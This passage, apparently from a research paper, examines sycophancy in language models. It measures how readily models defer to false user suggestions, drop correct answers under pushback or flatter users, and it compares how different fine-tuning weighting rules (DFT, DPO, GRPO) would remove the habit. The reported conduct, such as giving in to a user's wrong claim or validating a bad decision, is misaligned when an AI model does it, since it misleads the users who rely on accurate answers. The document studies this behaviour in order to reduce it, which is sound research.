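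HyTuning responds to growth in confidence, so it would treat an entrenched habit differently from the rules in earlier sections. If a model is already 99.9 percent confident in agreeing before it starts to reason, its confidence can hardly grow, so the verified correction keeps nearly all its weight. The correction loses weight when the model begins undecided and becomes more confident in agreeing as it reasons. Ma and colleagues had four experts review the reasoning and found that little growth in confidence was a sign of poorly supported conclusions, though strong growth did not guarantee good ones.

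In the Sydney example, the weight on the label determines whether such a mixture teaches the correction or trains it away. Suppose a developer trains on the correction and adds entropy minimization at equal strength. Under ordinary log-likelihood, the label pushes the correction up by 1 − p, which is larger than the entropy term's downward push at every value of p, so the model learns the correction from any starting point. Under DFT, the label's push is only p(1 − p), while the entropy term's opposing push is p(1 − p) · log((1 − p)/p). The entropy term is therefore stronger when the correction's starting probability is below about 0.27. All three sycophantic versions of the model start below that, so each would end up agreeing with the user more often than before, even though every label was right.

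## Sycophancy: how firmly it is held and whether training removes it

The calculations in earlier sections assume that a sycophantic model corrects the user with a probability of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. Confidence-based weighting slows the training that corrects sycophancy far more at 0.001 than at 0.1, so how serious the problem is depends on the probability in real models. Many studies have measured sycophancy, but most count how often a model changes its answer, which doesn't give the probability that the weighting rules use.

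### Kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy covers several behaviours. A model defers when it moves toward a guess or opinion that the user includes with the question. It capitulates when it answers and then drops that answer because the user objects. Social sycophancy protects the user's self-image, for example by endorsing a bad decision, and feedback sycophancy is excessive praise for the user's work. In these last two cases, there may be no correct answer to check the response against.

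*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate benchmark for each of three kinds of sycophancy. In the opinion test, users describe their beliefs and ask which of two positions the model supports, and the score is the share of replies that side with the user. In SycEval, the capitulation test, the model answers mathematical and medical questions and then faces increasingly elaborate rebuttals. The test counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. ELEPHANT, the social test, uses requests for advice, including Reddit posts whose readers thought the author was in the wrong. A language model judges whether each reply validates the user, avoids clear guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

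### How far a suggestion moves a model

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how firmly sycophancy is held. The researchers tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of open models, from base models through supervised fine-tuning and DPO to the released versions. The main models had seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers presented each multiple-choice question from four datasets once alone and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and both times read the model's probabilities for the option letters.

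The gap is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested one. The gap before any suggestion measures the model's firmness. The push is how much the suggestion shrinks the gap. The model flips when the suggested option becomes its top answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 and the wrong answer B 0.10. Its firmness is the log ratio of the two, log(0.80/0.10), or 2.1. After the user suggests B, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.55, and the log ratio is −0.45. The push is the drop of 2.5, which was enough to flip the answer. A second model starts at 0.98 and 0.01, a firmness of 4.6. The same push lowers its log ratio to about 2, so it keeps its answer.

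Post-training made every model firmer, multiplying the typical lead of its answer over the runner-up by two to twenty. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets. Yao and colleagues sorted each model's correctly answered questions into five groups by firmness. The push from a plain suggestion differed between groups by a factor of three at most, but firmness differed much more, so flips were most common in the least firm group. Among post-trained models, flips fell to a few percent in the firmest group.

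Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The researchers compared pairs of sentences, such as a professor's claim and a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the same sentence had the larger effect on both the released model and its base. Much of the effect didn't depend on anyone's opinion, since a sentence that merely listed B among the options had at least a third of the effect of a user insisting on B.

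Conversation gave a different result. The table shows how often models dropped a right answer on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when the user replied after the model had answered:

| User's reply | Models | Loosely held answers | Firmest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection with no alternative | Base | 20% or less, except Qwen2.5 | Near 0% |
| Objection with no alternative | Released | Over 50% | 6–52% |
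| "I think the answer is X" | Llama 3.1 base | About 50% | About 50% |
| "I think the answer is X" | Llama 3.1 and Mistral Instruct | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| "I think the answer is X" | Qwen2.5 Instruct | Nearly 100% | About 25% |

Base models mostly kept their answers after a bare objection, and every post-trained checkpoint gave up more answers than its base. When the user named an alternative, most released models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence would give up loosely held answers more readily.

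Sycophancy also varies greatly between models. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), pushback without any content overturned 38.6 percent of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reliably got right, but only 0.8 percent for Gemma 2 9B.

### The dispute over where it comes from

Several remedies in earlier sections need a checkpoint that predates the bad habit, from which they take the reference model or the weights. Early evidence conflicts on whether such a checkpoint exists for sycophancy. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased this tendency nor removed it. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Wei and colleagues,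 also in 2023, found it in the larger PaLM base models and reported that instruction tuning increased it.

Yao and colleagues attribute part of the wider disagreement to researchers measuring different behaviours. In their data, deference comes from pretraining and capitulation from post-training. But other studies from 2026 found capitulation in base models too.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They gave each model a short moral account and wrote its first verdict for it. They measured capitulation as how much more often the model abandoned that verdict when the user disagreed than when the user made a neutral remark. In the OLMo 3 7B base model, the difference was 54 percentage points. Most of it appeared late in pretraining, when the developers added data containing instructions. In Apertus 8B, capitulation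 stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. Capitulation typically changed by 11 points between the base and released models, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

Yang and colleagues tested three open models at each stage. These are the average scores in percent, where higher means more sycophantic:

| Benchmark | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Released |
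|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (capitulation) | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Opinions | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| ELEPHANT (social) | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Preference tuning raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Yet Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that capitulation in OLMo 3 7B rose from 12 to 32 percent during DPO. On SycEval, the same stage raised it only from 60.5 to 63.8 percent.

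The results probably differ because of what the user says. Blank and colleagues used short challenges to answers on MMLU, while the later SycEval rebuttals offer justifications and citations, which can move a model that would resist a bare objection. The opposing opinion in Huang and Cai's test also goes beyond a bare objection by stating the other verdict, and naming an alternative overturned half the answers of one base model that Yao and colleagues tested. The two teams agree on another model, Tülu 3 8B, in which they and Yao and colleagues found that DPO slightly reduced capitulation.

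At least in some model families, the base model might therefore serve as a reference that does not yet back down when a user objects without giving a reason. Deference to a claim in the prompt seems to be present already after pretraining, so the base model can't serve as a reference for that behavior.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that deference appears so early because models treat a user's claim as evidence, like other information in the prompt, but give it too much weight. Four frontier models followed false claims from apparently credible sources more often than they followed the user's own false claims. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if they agree in order to please the user.

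Training against sycophancy could also make models less likely to accept good suggestions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also accepted suggestions from credible sources less often (27 percent compared with 98). When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad removed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy from two smaller models, the models also accepted valid corrections from reliable sources less often.

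### Firmness about a fact is not entrenched sycophancy

A model can be very sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia and still be very likely to agree with a user who says Sydney. The training rules depend only on the probability of agreeing, because the user's claim is already in the prompt when training computes that probability.

For one-letter answers, the sycophantic answer's lead over the right one equals the push minus the firmness. If the tested model is the reference, this lead is also the reference log-ratio c from the section on DPO. In the worked case, c is 0.45 for the first model and about −2 for the second, so firmer knowledge makes the sycophantic answer less entrenched. Firmness does harm when the model's own belief is false, since a large lead also protects wrong answers from correction, as Yao and colleagues point out.

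To match the most sycophantic Sydney model, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.001, the push would have to exceed the firmness by 6.9 logits. A plain suggestion moved Llama 3.1 by two to four logits on average, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Even if the right answer had barely led beforehand, a push of four logits would leave it with a probability of about 0.02. Deference in the Llama models is therefore usually much milder than in that Sydney model. Released OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models moved further, so some of their answers could be more entrenched.

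In conversation, the push from a user's message must sometimes be far larger. Mistral Instruct's preferred answer typically leads by 14 to 16 logits in its chat format, yet nearly all its firmest answers flipped when the user named an alternative. If the same message moves loosely held answers by a similar amount, the probability of the right answer would fall well below 0.001. But the message might put the user's option only slightly ahead every time. The flip rate would be the same in both cases, because a wrong answer counts as a flip whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.999.

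Huang and Cai directly measured the probability that a model yields. One of their accounts describes someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. An opposing opinion raised the probability of abandoning the planted verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3, and from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's own chat model, which has the same base. At 0.94, the reply that stands firm has a probability of 0.06, so Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) would reinforce it about a seventeenth as strongly as ordinary fine-tuning would. That reduction is substantial, but much smaller than the thousandfold reduction at a probability of 0.001. In some released models, however, an opposing opinion overturned nearly every verdict, which implies much lower probabilities for standing firm.

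All these figures come from forced choices between a few letters or words, and ordinary replies may behave differently. *Check My Work?* (2025) also found that probability in GPT-4.1-nano moved to whichever option the user mentioned, but again only for option letters. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), how much a model may write before answering affects whether pushback makes it drop right answers or fix wrong ones. Nobody seems to have measured the total probability, or the entropy, of agreeing and correcting replies in free conversation before and after training against sycophancy.

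### How well ordinary training removes it

On simple factual questions, training can remove most sycophancy. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained SmolLM3-3B on 800 true/false questions, each accompanied by the user's opinion, and tested it on 100 others. Before training, adding the opinion changed about 23 percent of the model's answers. One of their methods, proposed by Wei and colleagues, fine-tunes the model on synthetic data in which the right answer doesn't depend on the user's opinion.

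| Method | Answers changed after training | Gain in accuracy when the user gives an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on synthetic data | 1% | 22 points |
| Fine-tuning only selected attention heads | 3% | 19 points |
| GRPO with correctness as the reward | 5% | 17 points |
| SMART (search for good reasoning, then reinforcement learning) | 17% | 0 points |

Fine-tuning's success is only weak evidence that the habit was shallow, because log-likelihood training removes even a firm habit fairly quickly. The GRPO result is more informative, because GRPO can reward only answers the model samples. With the groups of 64 used here, a correction with a probability of 0.001 would appear in about 6 percent of groups. Either most corrections were more common than that, or learning on easier questions spread to the harder ones.

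Preference training has a more mixed record. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, used DPO to teach four models to keep a right answer when the user insisted on a wrong one. Capitulation fell on three of the models but rose on Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least to begin with. The table compares two of the models on four datasets:

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B: starting rate | Llama: change | Gemma 3 4B: starting rate | Gemma: change |
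|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 43.7% | −26.6 | 36.1% | −16.7 |
| PopQA | 60.1% | −41.9 | 47.2% | −41.6 |
| AQuA | 87.1% | −25.9 | 20.0% | −4.2 |
| EX-FEVER | 91.2% | −32.9 | 96.4% | −5.3 |

DPO cut Llama's capitulation rate by more than 60 percent on the two datasets where the rate started lowest, but by only about a third on the other two. Gemma hardly improved on EX-FEVER, where it had capitulated almost every time. These results fit the idea that DPO has less effect on entrenched habits, but they could have other causes, since the datasets cover different tasks. Gemma also improved little on AQuA, where it had rarely capitulated. A rate across many questions isn't the model's probability of capitulating on any one of them, and the starting rates and the changes were measured on different splits of the data.

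The training also had the drawback that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad predict. On EX-FEVER, Llama became 49 to 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given real evidence. Adding examples of justified updating to the training data reduced this problem but didn't always solve it.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) used DPO to reduce sycophancy by 93 percent in Mistral 7B and 46 percent in Gemma 2 2B. The models had an internal signal that distinguishes false statements from true ones before training, and it was about as readable afterwards. They already detected the user's error, so training only had to change their replies. This supports the assumption that correcting the claim about Sydney requires no new knowledge.

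Training can also change sycophancy without direct examples of it. The OLMo 3 preference data contain no clear cases of a model giving in to an objection, but in half of the data, a large model that often capitulates wrote the preferred answers and a small one that rarely does wrote the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues found that DPO on that half raised the capitulation rate from 12 percent to 35 percent, while DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6 percent. The reversed-label result is the strongest sign that spillover could make up for weight lost on individual corrections, although that training favoured a much weaker model's answers throughout.

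Improvements on one kind of sycophancy carry over to other kinds less reliably. Removing weights that supported factual sycophancy had no consistent effect on feedback or social sycophancy. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), a DPO baseline steadily improved on its training objective but didn't reduce social sycophancy in open-ended advice. Tuning a few components worked well on the true/false questions, but in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), Gemma 2 2B still agreed with users' philosophical opinions about 90 percent of the time after a version of this method was applied.

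### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on corrections of sycophancy with a confidence-weighted rule and compared the result with ordinary training. In the closest comparison, Mytsyk and colleagues varied the reward instead. They also trained SmolLM3-3B with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. The respondents are 64 samples from the model, each containing an answer and a prediction of how common each answer will be. If 25 percent of the answers correct the user and the typical prediction was 10 percent, a correction receives a reward of log(0.25/0.10), or 0.92, while an agreement receives log(0.75/0.90), or −0.18. Training can therefore make corrections more common while they are still a minority, whereas rewarding the majority answer would make them less common.

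This reward cut the share of changed answers from 23 to 4 percent without using any correct answers. A second reward, which is larger for rarer answers, cut it by 15 percentage points. Two others, which reward matching another answer however common it is, did not reduce it. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rarity explains the difference, but they ran each version once, and the two unsuccessful rewards were also noisier. Rewarding only the accuracy of the predictions worked nearly as well, which the conjecture doesn't explain. The extra reward for rarity also can't correct a fully entrenched habit, because if all 64 answers agree with the user and predict agreement, every reward is zero.

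A direct test would keep the data fixed and change only the weighting rule:

1. Collect prompts in which the user states something false that the model gets right when asked neutrally. Estimate the probability that the starting model corrects the user on each one.
2. Sort the prompts into groups with probabilities near 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and hold some of each group back for testing.
3. Train copies of the model on the same corrections in the same order, using a different rule for each copy and several random seeds.
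4. Measure sycophancy separately for each group, along with the model's willingness to accept justified corrections.

The starting probabilities have to come from the model under test. Huang and Cai found that two models with the same base often yield on different questions. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, probabilities from its own DPO checkpoint identified the most vulnerable questions with a precision of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those from a sibling model.

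*Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o to write a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic answer to each of 400 prompts. It would be better to prompt the tested model to write its own corrections, because an unfamiliar style could lower their weight.

The next table predicts the probability of a correction after 400 steps, using the rough calculation from earlier sections. It treats each answer as a single token and leaves out spillover:

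| Rule | Starting at 0.1 | Starting at 0.01 | Starting at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Self-paced learning, threshold fixed at 3 | 0.82 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.014 | 0.0011 |
| Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning | 0.22 | 0.012 | 0.0010 |
| DFT | 0.24 | 0.011 | 0.0010 |
| DFT with a floor of 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.022 | 0.0022 |

A higher learning rate wouldn't remove the pattern, since at ten times the rate DFT would take the first group to 0.98 but the last only to 0.0011. If the last group improved much more than this in practice, spillover would be the likely reason. Training another copy on the 0.1 group alone, then testing it on the other two, would show how much of the improvement comes from milder cases. Adding GRPO to the comparison would test the p(1 − p) factor in the covariance formula of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia.

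The last group might be nearly empty, and then the worry would hardly apply to that model. Researchers could then deliberately train the model to be sycophantic and repeat the test. They could start with the original OLMo 3 preference pairs, which nearly tripled capitulation, but reaching a probability of 0.001 would probably also require training on open flattery.
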